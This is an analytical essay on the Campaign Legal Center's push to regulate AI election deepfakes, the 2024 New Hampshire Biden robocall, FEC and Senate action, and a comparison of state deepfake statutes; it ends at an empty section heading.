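# Trevor Potter's Campaign Legal Center and State Deepfake Election Laws in the 2024 Cycle

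## Trevor Potter, the Campaign Legal Center and their case for regulation

The Campaign Legal Center (CLC) is a nonpartisan, nonprofit legal organisation in Washington, D.C., that works on American election law, including the rules on who may spend money on campaigns and what they must disclose. Trevor Potter founded it in 2002 and is its president. Potter is a Republican and a former chairman of the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that enforces federal campaign finance law. He was general counsel to John McCain's presidential campaigns in 2000 and 2008, and he advised the drafters of the Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act of 2002. In 2023 he and CLC began working on political deepfakes, which are realistic fake audio, video or images showing a person saying or doing something they did not.

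A legislature can regulate election deepfakes in two main ways. It can require a disclaimer in the ad saying that AI made or altered the content, or it can prohibit people from distributing certain deepfakes, in some states even with a label. Both approaches regulate political speech, so both must satisfy the First Amendment, though usually under different tests. Courts generally apply strict scrutiny to a law that bans speech because of its content, which requires the law to serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Few laws pass. Campaign disclosure rules face a milder test, exacting scrutiny, which requires a substantial relation to an important interest and narrow tailoring. An opponent can challenge a law only as it applies to one speaker, or can bring a facial challenge, asking a court to strike down the whole law. CLC later defended California's deepfake law in an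 amicus brief, a legal argument filed by someone who is not a party to the case.

### The testimony of September 2023

Potter made his case to the Senate Rules Committee on 27 September 2023. His written testimony, *Statement of Trevor Potter* (2023), starts with money. He cited an estimate that federal election spending exceeded $14.4 billion in 2020. Much election spending goes to ads, and campaign finance law gives voters some help in deciding which to believe by requiring many ads to name their sponsor, candidates to "stand by" their messages, and spenders to file reports. Voters can discount an attack on a candidate if they know that a rival paid for it.

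Potter argued that AI defeats that kind of judgement. A convincing fake can mislead voters about who is speaking, what the person said, or whether an event happened at all. Naming the sponsor does little to correct this, since the "paid for by" line can be accurate even when the footage is invented. Potter granted that Photoshop, voice actors and impersonators could already do something similar, but he thought AI had made it easier for anyone to produce a realistic fake. He also granted that no one could know how such ads would affect a particular election. His case rested on the risk of deception and a handful of early incidents, including AI images of Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci that Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign had shared.

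Finally, Potter argued that a narrow law against AI fraud in elections would have a strong constitutional basis. The Supreme Court has recognised that voters have a First Amendment interest in being able to assess political messages, and Potter said there is no competing right to defraud voters on purpose.

Ari Cohn, free speech counsel at the think tank TechFreedom, disputed this at the same hearing. Cohn said that the First Amendment protects false political speech too, and that legal fraud normally requires that someone relied on the lie and was harmed by it. A deepfake law that presumes reliance and harm departs from the ordinary idea of fraud. Cohn also thought a law aimed at AI would miss much of the problem. In 2012, for example, Mitt Romney's campaign used no AI when it cut lines from a Barack Obama speech so that Obama seemed to belittle business owners.

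Potter stated his position most precisely in his reply, recorded in the transcript of the Senate Committee on Rules and Administration's *AI and the Future of Our Elections* (2023). He considered the Romney ad permissible because Obama had said those words, and a rival may interpret or misinterpret them. In his view, a candidate may also say falsely that an opponent opposes abortion rights, because the candidate is then speaking for himself. But someone who fabricates the opponent's voice saying new words is counterfeiting the opponent's speech, not giving an opinion about the opponent, and Potter did not think the First Amendment covers that.

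A court could apply this line without much trouble, which matters a lot in a speech law. But the line fits poorly with the argument that led up to it. If the harm is that voters can no longer judge what they see, a skilful splice can do the same harm as a synthetic clip. Potter's line depends on what the speaker can claim as his own expression and ignores the harm to the viewer. Neil Chilson, a research fellow at Utah State University's Center for Growth and Opportunity, doubted that a law could ban damaging fakes while allowing an AI video that shows a politician saying something he never said, but whose content is true and makes him look good.

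### Prohibition, disclaimer and enforcement

Potter asked the FEC to declare that the existing federal offence of fraudulent misrepresentation covers AI fakes, and asked Congress to then widen that offence. He also wanted Congress to pass a new, narrow prohibition on using AI to deceive voters or disrupt the running of elections, and to require disclaimers on ads that use AI in a material way. He repeated these proposals that autumn in an op-ed for The Hill, *How to safeguard democracy from AI disinformation*, where he put the prohibition first and urged Congress to pass a bipartisan Senate bill that would enact one.

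Potter wanted to prohibit the most pernicious fraud and manipulation. For other material uses of AI, he thought a disclaimer was enough because it puts the viewer on notice. The disclaimer could vary with the concern, from a bare statement that the ad used AI to an account of what the AI had depicted, altered or imitated. Potter did not want to leave regulation to companies. Google's parent, Alphabet, had just announced a labelling rule for paid political ads, but it did not apply to Facebook or X, and Alphabet could drop it at any time.

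The critics' strongest objection was to the disclaimer. Chilson pointed out that AI already focuses cameras, sorts image libraries and cleans up backgrounds, so a broad labelling rule could cover nearly every campaign ad, and the label would then be of no use to viewers. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made the same point in a statement for the hearing, and Cohn added that deceptive ads would be harder to spot because they would look just like honest ones. Potter's written testimony was open to this objection because it applied the disclaimer to content "materially altered, created, or otherwise influenced" by AI, and "otherwise influenced" could cover a great deal. His spoken testimony and later op-ed limited the disclaimer to material creation, alteration or falsification.

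Potter offered three options for enforcement without choosing among them. The FEC could use its ordinary civil procedure, which he called often gridlocked and slow. Congress could add criminal penalties for the Justice Department to enforce. Or it could create a private right of action, so that a candidate targeted by a deepfake could go straight to federal court for rapid relief. A ruling after election day does little for the candidate.

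### The gaps in the misrepresentation statute

Potter wanted the FEC to use existing law, but in the same testimony he explained why that law would have limited effect. The Federal Election Campaign Act contains two bans on fraudulent misrepresentation. The first bans anyone from raising money by fraudulently posing as acting for a candidate or party. The second covers campaign speech and applies only to federal candidates, their employees and agents, and organisations under their control. They may not fraudulently present themselves as speaking or acting for another candidate or a party on a matter "damaging" to that candidate or party.

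So the ban on false campaign speech does not cover anonymous social media users or super PACs, which can spend without limit on elections as long as they stay independent of the candidates. The word "damaging" narrows the ban further, because the FEC reads it to mean communications "intended to suppress votes" for the misrepresented candidate or party. The ban therefore does not cover a fake that hurts no particular candidate. CLC gave the example of an AI-made election official who tells voters that any past conviction bars them from voting for life.

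Besides the Trump and Fauci images, Potter's testimony described a super PAC's AI copy of a candidate's voice and an anonymous deepfake in the Chicago mayoral race. The statute would have caught little of this, because only the images came from a federal candidate's campaign.

Potter noted that since 2004 the FEC had asked Congress in its annual recommendations to close these gaps by extending the offence to all persons who purport to act for candidates or for real or fictitious political committees, and by deleting the "damaging" requirement. He endorsed both changes but thought them insufficient because a deepfake need not show a candidate at all, so he also wanted a separate prohibition.

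### The FEC declines to make a rule

The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen had already asked the FEC to act. The commissioners deadlocked on its first petition in June 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* (2024). In July, the group filed a second petition, requesting a rule that the misrepresentation ban covers deliberately false AI content about an opponent unless the ad clearly discloses it. The FEC agreed to take public comment on this petition and received more than 2,000 comments.

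Campaign Legal Center and Protect Democracy (2023), the latter another nonpartisan advocacy group, filed their comment to the FEC on 16 October. They argued that a candidate who uses AI to speak falsely as an opponent already breaks the statute, because it isn't limited to particular tools or methods, and that campaigns deserve to know this before the FEC penalises them. They suggested a safe harbour for clearly labelled content. They conceded that the FEC had no power to ban AI in political ads outright, that such a ban would probably be unconstitutional, and that only Congress could extend the law to outside groups.

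The Republican National Committee and other opponents read the statute as forbidding only impersonation, meaning a false claim to speak with another campaign's authority. On that reading, the DeSantis campaign did not violate the statute with the Fauci images because it never pretended to be Trump's campaign. The Institute for Free Speech (2024), a group that opposes many campaign finance restrictions, likewise told the FEC that the proposed rule would exceed the agency's authority.

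Potter's use of existing law depends on whether a deepfake of an opponent counts as speaking "for" that opponent, and he told the committee that he thought it did. The FEC's record partly supports him. When the FEC explained its regulation in 2002, it gave the example of a candidate who sends out damaging letters and fraudulently attributes them to an opponent, and a deepfake is much like a video version of such a letter. In 1993, however, the FEC found no violation in a satirical mailer that put false statements in a candidate's mouth, because the mailer identified its real source. It later found reason to believe that a California campaign had broken the law in the 2000 election by sending a letter on the local Democrats' letterhead that identified the true sender only in very small print on the envelope's back flap. On these precedents, Potter's reading is fairly strong for a deepfake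 that hides its origin but weak for one that accurately names its sponsor.

On 19 September 2024, less than seven weeks before the election, the FEC declined to open a rulemaking. Three commissioners voted against a new rulemaking, one voted for it and two abstained, according to *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI* from the AAPC, the trade association of political consultants. The commission then adopted an interpretive rule by 5 votes to 1. The rule, *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024), describes the statute as "technology neutral", meaning that it applies to AI-assisted media just as it applies to forged signatures. But the rule binds neither the commission nor the public. As The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* pointed out, it also leaves open the disputed question of whether a false depiction of a candidate amounts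 to fraudulent misrepresentation. The FEC would decide that question case by case.

Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana Broussard called the interpretive rule an important bipartisan step. Ellen Weintraub, the Democratic vice chair, thought the FEC could have finished a real rule before the election had it moved faster. The Republican chairman, Sean Cooksey, wrote in his *Concurring Statement* that a deepfake of an opponent goes "well beyond the statute's terms" and is closer to defamation, a matter for state courts. He added that the agency had no expertise in AI and that even a tightly drawn ban would probably fail strict scrutiny, because less restrictive alternatives exist. For that last point he cited the Supreme Court's remark in *Citizens United* that disclosure is less restrictive than broader regulation of speech. Cooksey was not endorsing AI disclaimers, but his argument favours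 them over Potter's prohibition.

### Three bills in the Senate

While the FEC deliberated, Potter pressed Congress. In a letter of 13 May 2024, Campaign Legal Center (2024) endorsed three bipartisan bills before the Rules Committee that matched much of his testimony. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act (S. 2770) would have banned knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated media about federal candidates to influence an election or raise money. Candidates could have sought damages and a court order to remove the material. The AI Transparency in Elections Act (S. 3875) would have required a disclaimer on political ads "substantially generated" by AI. It exempted minor work such as resizing and colour editing, which partly addressed the objection about labels on everything. The Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act (S. 3897) would have had a federal agency write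 voluntary guidelines for election offices. Potter cited a University of Maryland survey in which 84 per cent of registered voters favoured banning deepfakes in political ads and 83 per cent favoured clear labels.

Two days later the committee approved the guidelines bill 11–0 and the other two 9–2, according to Senator Amy Klobuchar's office. Klobuchar chaired the committee and sponsored all three bills. On 31 July she asked the full Senate to pass the prohibition and the disclaimer bill by unanimous consent, which any single senator can block, and named Potter among the prohibition's supporters. Deb Fischer of Nebraska, the committee's senior Republican, objected to both bills. In the Congressional Record (2024), Fischer called the prohibition overly broad and its terms vague enough to chill protected speech, and said it would cover ads made with common editing programs. Fischer also said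 the disclaimer bill recycled partisan proposals that had already failed.

None of the three became law before that Congress ended in January 2025. Klobuchar and four colleagues reintroduced the prohibition in March 2025 as *S. 1213*, but as of June 2026 LegiScan, a legislative tracking service, showed no action on it beyond referral to the Rules Committee. In July 2026 two California Democrats, Senator Adam Schiff and Representative Ro Khanna, reintroduced the AI Ads Act, which would write the FEC's recommendations into law and drop the "damaging" test, much as Potter had urged almost three years earlier. The news agency IANS reported in *Bill Targets Fraudulent AI Political Ads* (2026) that 30 states had similar laws; Klobuchar had said on the Senate floor in July 2024 that 18 did. With Congress and the FEC both stalled, the rules written specifically for deepfakes in campaign ads came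 from state legislatures.

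## The New Hampshire robocall and the other incidents used as evidence

On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of the state's voters got a phone call in what sounded like Joe Biden's voice. The recorded message complained that Republicans were pushing Democrats and independents to vote in the Republican primary ("What a bunch of malarkey"). It then said, "It's important that you save your vote for the November election," and claimed that voting on Tuesday would only help Republicans elect Donald Trump again. Biden had not recorded the message, and people who vote in a primary can still vote in November.

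The call came four months after Potter's testimony. It gave CLC its first American example of a fake that told people not to vote.

### Who made the call

Steve Kramer, a political consultant who says he has worked on campaigns in 38 states, ordered the robocall. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, investigated, and its *Forfeiture Order* (2024) describes what Kramer did, based on emails, texts and an interview with him. Kramer wrote the script and included "malarkey" because he considered it Biden's catchphrase. At 8:57 on Saturday morning he emailed the script to an acquaintance, a New Orleans street magician. The magician made the recording with software from the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs and sent back two versions by 10:13. Kramer's father paid the magician $150.

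Kramer also wanted a local number for the caller ID, because people are more likely to answer one, and he found it in FEC filings. It belonged to Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was treasurer of a super PAC asking Democrats to write in Biden's name. Biden was not on the ballot. The Democratic National Committee had taken away New Hampshire's early place in the primary calendar at Biden's request.

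Kramer asked a calling firm, Voice Broadcasting, to place about 25,000 calls to likely Democratic primary voters. The firm placed 9,581 that evening. The recording told people to call Sullivan's number if they wanted no more calls, and some of them reached her at dinner.

Kramer says he meant the call as a warning about AI. *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025) reports his testimony that he worried about the lack of regulation and made it his New Year's resolution to act. The evidence is mixed. Kramer told investigators that he chose Sullivan partly for her media contacts and knew she would "blow it up", which fits a publicity stunt. But when the first news stories appeared, he sent the magician a link with a long "shhh", and the magician says Kramer told him that no one could trace the call. Kramer admitted his part only after the magician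 went to the press a month later.

Kramer had also worked for Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden for the nomination. NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reported that Phillips's campaign denied any involvement. Kramer says he acted alone.

### The fines, the trial and the lawsuit

On 8 February 2024 the FCC ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" voices under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, the main federal law on robocalls. Callers may still use AI voices, under the same restrictions as other artificial or recorded ones. The law firm Wiley explained this in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), correcting the many headlines that said AI robocalls were now illegal. The ruling probably made little difference to Kramer's liability, since his message was a recording and the act already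 covered prerecorded messages.

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million under another law, the Truth in Caller ID Act, which forbids sending a false number with intent to defraud or cause harm. It proposed the fine in May 2024 and imposed it in September, after Kramer had offered no defence. The FCC started from $1,000 for each of the 3,000 calls its staff had verified, then doubled the total because the conduct was deliberate, egregious and harmful. Lingo Telecom, the phone company that originated some of the calls, settled for $1 million in August 2024.

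Kramer has refused to pay, and the FCC cannot force him to. Under a 2026 Supreme Court decision, an FCC penalty is only an initial, non-binding finding, according to Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ's Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026). To collect, the Justice Department would have to sue in federal court and prove the case anew.

New Hampshire charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate. On 13 June 2025 a jury acquitted him of all 22, although he admitted ordering the call. Ramer reported that the defence had argued that the voter suppression law did not apply because the primary, which the national party had not sanctioned, was a meaningless straw poll. The defence also argued that Kramer had not impersonated a candidate, since the recording never gave Biden's name and Biden had not declared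 himself a candidate in that primary. Neither argument concerned AI, and the verdict does not show which one persuaded the jurors.

In March 2024, the League of Women Voters, a civic group that works on voting rights, and three voters who received the call sued Kramer and three companies. All three companies settled. Voice Broadcasting and its affiliate Life Corporation settled through a consent judgment that the court approved on 29 May 2025, according to Free Speech For People's *Court-Approved Settlement Resolves League of Women Voters' Robocall Lawsuit* (2025). Those two companies acknowledged that the call "had the potential to intimidate voters".

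Kramer never appeared, so on 21 November 2025 the judge entered a default judgment against him. It awarded each of the three voters $7,500 and banned Kramer from running such calls anywhere in the country. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Kramer said he would not pay this either, because a jury had already acquitted him. A magistrate judge had rejected that reasoning a month earlier in a *Report and Recommendation* (US District Court for the District of New Hampshire, 2025). The civil claims rested on different statutes, and the voters only had to show that their case was more likely true than not.

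The judgment is a fairly weak precedent, though the League of Women Voters called it a "critical" one. By defaulting, Kramer conceded the facts alleged against him, and nobody argued his side. The magistrate judge also assumed, without deciding, that private parties can sue under the voter intimidation section of the Voting Rights Act, a question on which other courts disagree.

### Did the call expose a gap in the law?

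CLC cited the robocall in a public article, a letter to a California committee and a court brief. *How Artificial Intelligence Influences Elections and What We Can Do About It* (Campaign Legal Center, 2024) used it as the example of AI being used to suppress turnout. CLC wrote that an average voter might reasonably have believed the message and obeyed it, "effectively disenfranchising them". The letter, *CLC Support for AB 2839 (Pellerin), Relating to Elections* (Campaign Legal Center, 2024), was sent in April 2024 to support a bill to prohibit certain election deepfakes. The robocall was the only American incident in it, though CLC also referred briefly to Slovakia, Bangladesh, Argentina and Pakistan. In its June 2025 brief defending the California law, CLC called the robocall the most prominent presidential deepfake of the 2024 cycle (Campaign Legal Center, 2025).

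There is no good evidence on how many people, if any, the call kept from voting. Fortune (2024) reported that Kramer told reporters it had not suppressed turnout and pointed to Biden's wide margin as a write-in candidate. That margin is weak evidence, because a candidate can win easily even if some of his supporters stay home. The three voters who sued all recognised the call as fake and voted, but they are unlikely to be representative of everyone who answered it.

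The legal inference is weaker than the factual one. According to the FCC and the federal court, Kramer broke at least five existing laws: the two federal telephone laws, the Voting Rights Act, a New Hampshire law requiring recorded political messages to identify who is behind them, and another against misrepresenting the origin of a political call. None of these laws depends on AI, so Kramer would have broken the same five if he had hired a good impressionist to imitate Biden.

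CLC acknowledged part of this in a footnote to its brief, writing that voter suppression was already illegal in New Hampshire but that state law did not prohibit Kramer from making a deepfake or distributing it "to the public generally". That gap is real, because most of the five laws would not have applied if he had posted the same audio on social media, with no caller ID to falsify and no phone call to regulate. But the robocall is an odd example of the gap, because Kramer used the telephone, where the law was already strict.

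New Hampshire passed two deepfake laws that summer. CLC told the court that the scandal had prompted the legislature to introduce them, but the dates do not support this. The text of *HB 1432-FN* (2023) dates from 6 December 2023, and the House introduced *HB 1596-FN* (2024) on 3 January 2024, more than two weeks before the call. The scandal may well have helped them pass.

It is also unclear whether either law would have applied to Kramer. HB 1596, which the governor signed on 2 August 2024, prohibits distributing an undisclosed deepfake of "a candidate, election official, or party on the state or local ballot" within 90 days of an election. Biden was not on the ballot, so Kramer's lawyers could have made much the same argument as they did at his trial. The law lets the candidate or official in the deepfake sue, but not the voters who hear it.

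HB 1432, which took effect on 1 January 2025, is harsher. The final text, New Hampshire General Court's *HB 1432-FN* (2024), makes it a felony to knowingly make or distribute a deepfake for the purpose of embarrassing, defaming or otherwise harming the person it depicts. Kramer aimed his fake at voters, and to convict him under this law a prosecutor would have had to prove that he also meant to harm Biden.

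A broader law could avoid these problems. Common Cause, an advocacy group that backed California's AB 2839, said the law would have addressed the Biden call. According to CLC, the bill covered elected officials as well as candidates, so it would not have mattered whether Biden was on the ballot.

### The other incidents

Two of the examples in Potter's testimony came from the 2023 contest for the Republican presidential nomination. Ron DeSantis's campaign posted an online video that mixed AI images of Trump hugging Anthony Fauci with real photographs, without labeling the fakes. In a July 2023 ad, Never Back Down, a super PAC supporting DeSantis, used an unlabeled AI clone of Trump's voice to read out an attack on Iowa's governor. But Trump had written those words himself in a social media post, so the ad is a doubtful example under Potter's own test, which is whether a fake puts new words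 in an opponent's mouth. Trump won the nomination easily, so neither fake did him much harm.

The Chicago case better supports CLC's argument that state and local candidates are the most vulnerable. In February 2023 someone anonymously posted a clip in which Paul Vallas, a candidate for mayor, seemed to say that in his day police could kill 17 or 18 people and "nobody would bat an eye". Thousands of people viewed it before it came down. The White House could tell the national press within a day that the Biden call was fake, while a mayoral candidate has far fewer ways to reach the people who heard a clip. Vallas came first in the opening round and lost the April runoff, but neither result shows whether he lost votes because of the clip.

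As evidence of foreign interference, CLC's brief relied on a Washington Post report about John Mark Dougan, an American who ran fake news websites. Russia's military intelligence service reportedly paid Dougan to produce deepfakes and other false stories against Kamala Harris's campaign. One was audio in which Barack Obama seemed to suggest that Democrats had ordered the July 2024 attempt on Trump's life. Another was a video in which an AI-generated man, claiming to be a former student of Harris's running mate, Tim Walz, accused Walz of abuse. These are much more sinister than the DeSantis images, and the Walz video spread widely, though CLC offered no evidence that it changed votes. State laws can do least about cases like these, because a Russian agency will not add a disclaimer to its forgeries and a state court has little power over it.

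The Indiana case is the only one in which CLC could point to a state deepfake law that worked. Mike Braun, a Republican senator who ran for governor in 2024 and won, aired an ad showing his opponent at a podium in front of supporters with signs reading "NO GAS STOVES!" His campaign had altered the image, and the signs had never existed. The ad lacked the disclaimer that Indiana had recently begun to require on such content. After reporters asked about it, the campaign replaced the ad with a labelled version and boasted of complying.

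The law probably helped by giving the reporters a rule to ask about. But the campaign corrected the ad under pressure from the press, without action by a court or regulator, and only after viewers had seen it unlabelled. The fake was also fairly mild, since it put words on supporters' signs and did not alter what the opponent said.

### How much deepfakes mattered in 2024

CLC told the court that the 2024 cycle was "replete with examples" of deepfakes. Examples alone cannot show how common deepfakes were or how they affected voters. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published in December 2024 by the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, is the best-known attempt at a count, and it found less than the warnings of 2023 had suggested. The paper covers every case in the magazine Wired's database of AI use in that year's elections around the world. It examines the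 purpose of each and estimates what it would have cost to make something similar without AI.

In 39 of the 78 cases, they found no intent to deceive. Some campaigns, for instance, had used AI to translate a candidate's speech or make ordinary campaign material. Where there was intent to deceive, they thought the makers could usually have got a similar result cheaply without AI, for example with an impersonator or misleading editing. They concluded that political misinformation depends more on people's demand for it than on the tools for making it.

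This fits the robocall rather well, because an impressionist could have read Kramer's script. But the database held only cases that someone had noticed and reported, so it was most likely to miss a good fake sent to a few thousand voters in a local race. Kapoor and Narayanan also did not measure persuasion. Their findings count against the claim that AI transformed the 2024 elections, but Potter had argued only that easier fakes raised the risk of deception, and Kramer was able to get his fake in 76 minutes.

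National party committees have since used the technique openly. In October 2025, early in the 2026 midterm campaign, the Republicans' Senate campaign committee released a video of Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, saying of the government shutdown that "every day gets better for us". Schumer had said this to a reporter, but not on camera, and the committee used AI to create the footage. A mark on the video identified it as AI-generated. A disclaimer law would generally allow such an ad if the label were clear enough, but a law that prohibits even labelled deepfakes might not. Under that kind of prohibition, a court would have to decide whether real words in invented footage deceive anyone.

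## How the state laws work and what the Campaign Legal Center supported

Only five states had laws on election deepfakes before 2024, according to Public Citizen's *25 States Enact Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes*. By May 2025, another 20 had passed one. A few of those laws passed in early 2025, so probably a little over 20 states had one on election day 2024. Maryland became the 30th state in May 2026, according to Public Citizen's *30 States Now Have Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes*. A month later, the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which does research for state lawmakers, counted 31.

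The counts also differ depending on whether they include laws that courts have blocked. Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* reported in August 2026, citing NCSL, that 29 of the 31 laws were in effect because courts had permanently blocked California's and Hawaii's. Trackers also disagree about how many states ban deepfakes outright. NCSL lists Maryland, Minnesota and Texas as prohibiting certain deepfakes even when labeled, and the other 28 states as requiring disclosure, according to Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026). MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* also counts Oregon's law as a ban.

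The Campaign Legal Center (CLC) did its own survey of state laws for a brief it filed in June 2025, citing statutes from 23 states besides California. It sorted most of them into prohibitions and disclaimer rules, and noted that some states regulate deepfakes only by letting the people depicted sue. CLC described Michigan's law as a prohibition, while the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) lists it under disclosure because Michigan allows deepfakes that carry the required label. NCSL's classification is more useful to a campaign, which mostly wants to know whether it can run an ad.

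### Five statutes compared

The laws of Minnesota, Michigan, Florida, Washington and Texas differ on nearly every point that a campaign lawyer would check.

| State | Media covered | When the law applies | Effect of a label | Who can act | Penalty for a first offence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | Video, audio and images | 90 days before a party convention, and from the start of absentee voting before a primary or general election | None | Prosecutors; the attorney general, the person depicted or an injured candidate can seek an injunction | Usually up to 90 days in jail and $1,000; a state or local candidate also forfeits the nomination or office |
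| Michigan | AI-made video, audio and images | 90 days before an election | Makes the deepfake lawful | Prosecutors; the attorney general, the person depicted, an injured candidate or a voters' group can seek a permanent injunction | Up to 90 days in jail and $500 |
| Florida | AI-made content in political ads | No window in the AI section itself | Satisfies the law | Anyone can complain to the Florida Elections Commission | Civil penalties; a first-degree misdemeanour for some sponsors |
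| Washington | Digitally manipulated video, audio and images in certain ads | 60 days before an election | Full defence | The candidate depicted | Damages and legal fees, no criminal penalty |
| Texas | Video only | 30 days before an election | No exception | Prosecutors | Class A misdemeanour |

All five laws concern false depictions of real people, but only Michigan and Florida make AI part of the definition. Texas doesn't specify any technology. The Minnesota Legislature's *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election* covers any realistic fake whose production depended substantially on "technical means", which includes ordinary editing software but not a human impressionist.

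This choice matters because of an objection to the state laws. *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology* (Powers Gardner and Cleland, 2026) argues that a narrow definition of AI lets a bad actor tell the same lie with another tool, while a broad one may cover routine photo and video editing. The first half of the objection is a fair criticism of Michigan, where a campaign could make the same fake by hand without breaking the state's deepfake law. It is much weaker against Minnesota, whose definition depends on whether a reasonable person would believe the fake.

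Washington's definition has a different weakness. Washington State Legislature's *Action by candidate for relief and damages* requires the fake to leave a "fundamentally different" impression from that of the "unaltered, original version". That wording fits a doctored clip, but a cloned voice speaking new words may have no original version, so a sponsor could argue that the law does not apply. The legislature renumbered this section in January 2026 but did not change its 2023 wording.

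The states also differ on what a prosecutor or candidate must prove about the sender's state of mind, and Michigan requires the most. The Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Election Law* requires that the sender know the media is false, intend to harm a candidate, and intend to change votes by making people believe the fake. Both the harm and the change in votes must also be reasonably likely. In Minnesota, it is enough that the sender recklessly disregarded whether the item was a deepfake and meant to influence an election. The second condition excludes very few senders of political ads, because almost all of them mean to influence an election.

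CLC's survey made Florida's law sound broader than it is. It said the law requires a disclaimer on any political ad with content made wholly or partly by generative AI. But the Florida Legislature's *Use of artificial intelligence* adds two conditions: the content must appear to show a real person doing something they never did, and its maker must have intended to injure a candidate or deceive voters about a ballot issue. Neil Chilson's objection to broad labelling rules would be a serious problem for the law as CLC described it, but the actual law does not cover most harmless uses of AI.

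The deepfake offence in the Texas Legislature's *Election Code* applies to a person who both creates the video and causes its distribution, so a consultant who paid someone else to make it could at least argue that the offence does not apply to them. The code also defines a deepfake video as one created "with the intent to deceive". Trackers list the section as a ban because it contains no exception for labelled videos, but a large and honest label would make that intent hard to prove.

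### A fake voice two days before a primary

Suppose a consultant clones the voice of a candidate for governor. Two days before the primary, the consultant sends the candidate's supporters an unlabelled robocall in which the candidate seems to tell them to stay home. The call does not name a sponsor.

The call is a crime in Minnesota because the law covers sound recordings, absentee voting has begun, and the consultant plainly wants to influence the result. A label at the start of the call would not have made it legal. The candidate can immediately ask a court for an injunction. But the deepfake law would not apply if the consultant had hired an impressionist.

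Michigan's law also covers the call if prosecutors can prove intent and likely effect. But the candidate cannot use it to stop the calls before the vote. The statute forbids preliminary injunctions, which courts issue while a case is pending, and permits only permanent ones. To get one, the candidate must also show by clear and convincing evidence that the consultant knew the recording was false. The law would not have applied if the consultant had included a disclaimer, read clearly at the beginning and end of the recording.

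Florida's law is harder to apply. It requires audio to carry a spoken disclaimer of at least three seconds, but it covers only certain kinds of political advertising. The broadest-sounding kind, the "miscellaneous advertisement", is limited to media such as billboards, radio, television and newspapers, according to an analysis by the Florida Senate, so the call would have to qualify as a political advertisement or an electioneering communication. If it does, anyone can file a complaint and the elections commission must offer an expedited hearing. But the criminal penalty applies only to a person identified in another legally required disclaimer as paying for, sponsoring or approving the ad. A consultant who leaves his name off the call may have broken other rules, but this misdemeanour does not apply to him.

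Washington's law probably doesn't cover the call. It applies only to ads that meet the definition in the Washington State Legislature's *Electioneering communication*, which lists broadcasts, digital communications, mailings, billboards and newspapers, but not telephone calls. A court might treat an internet-based robocall as a digital communication, but the ad must also meet a cost threshold, which is $1,000 in the statute and now $2,000 according to the state's Public Disclosure Commission. Robocalls are cheap, so a small batch could fall below the threshold.

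Texas's deepfake offence does not apply, because the call is not a video. In 2025 the Texas House passed a bill, HB 366, that would have regulated altered images and audio recordings as well. Its text refers to a candidate's "appearance, speech, or conduct that did not occur in reality", which fits a cloned voice. However, the provision was not in the code in August 2026. A prosecutor might instead use an older Texas offence of misrepresenting one's identity in a campaign communication, which has no time window and does not depend on how the caller produced the voice.

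The results change if the voice belongs to a president who is not on the ballot, as was the case with Joe Biden in New Hampshire. Minnesota's law would still apply, because it does not require the person depicted to be a candidate. Michigan's would be harder to use, because the prosecutor would have to identify a candidate whom the consultant meant to harm. Washington's law does not cover federal candidates.

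The incident CLC cited most often would be a clear offence under only one of these five laws. A Louisiana law of May 2026 addresses this kind of incident more directly. It requires campaign calls that use AI to reproduce a public figure's voice to disclose this at the beginning. The Kansas Press Association reported fines of up to $2,500 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones.

### CLC's letter for the California bill

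CLC supported a broader law. On 4 April 2024 it wrote to Gail Pellerin, the chair of the California Assembly's elections committee, in support of Pellerin's bill, AB 2839. According to the letter, the bill would ban distributing AI-made political communications that show candidates, elected officials or election officials doing or saying things they did not. The ban would begin 120 days before an election and would also cover materially false depictions of voting sites and election equipment. For those depictions and for fakes of election officials, it would continue for 60 days after the vote.

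CLC said AB 2839 would cover robocalls, mailers and television ads, so it would have closed the gaps in Washington and Texas. CLC also praised the bill's fast track for injunctions, the kind of rapid relief Potter had wanted. Michigan's law takes nearly the opposite approach to injunctions.

The coverage of voting equipment now looks more justified. Powers Gardner and Cleland, who are critics of these laws, reported that during California's June 2026 primary someone used AI to alter footage of ballot counting in Los Angeles County to support claims of fraud. Washington's law would apply to such a fake only if it altered a candidate's appearance or words, and a Michigan prosecutor would have to show that it misrepresented a person and was meant to hurt a candidate.

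But the letter is weak on the constitutional question. CLC called the bill "narrowly tailored and consistent with the First Amendment" but gave no argument for this. According to CLC's summary, a label exempted a deepfake from the ban only when candidates used AI to portray themselves. A narrowly tailored law restricts no more speech than its purpose requires, so one would expect CLC to explain why a disclaimer would not be enough, or why the ban had to last 120 days when most states with a time limit chose 90.

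The letter's summary of the ban also left out any requirement that the fake deceive someone, so read literally it would cover an obvious parody. CLC was more careful on its website, where *CLC Testimony in Support of California AB 2839* described the target as "deceptive and materially false" communications. By supporting AB 2839, CLC accepted a ban on a much wider range of election speech than Potter had proposed to the Senate.

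### Do people obey the laws, and does anyone enforce them?

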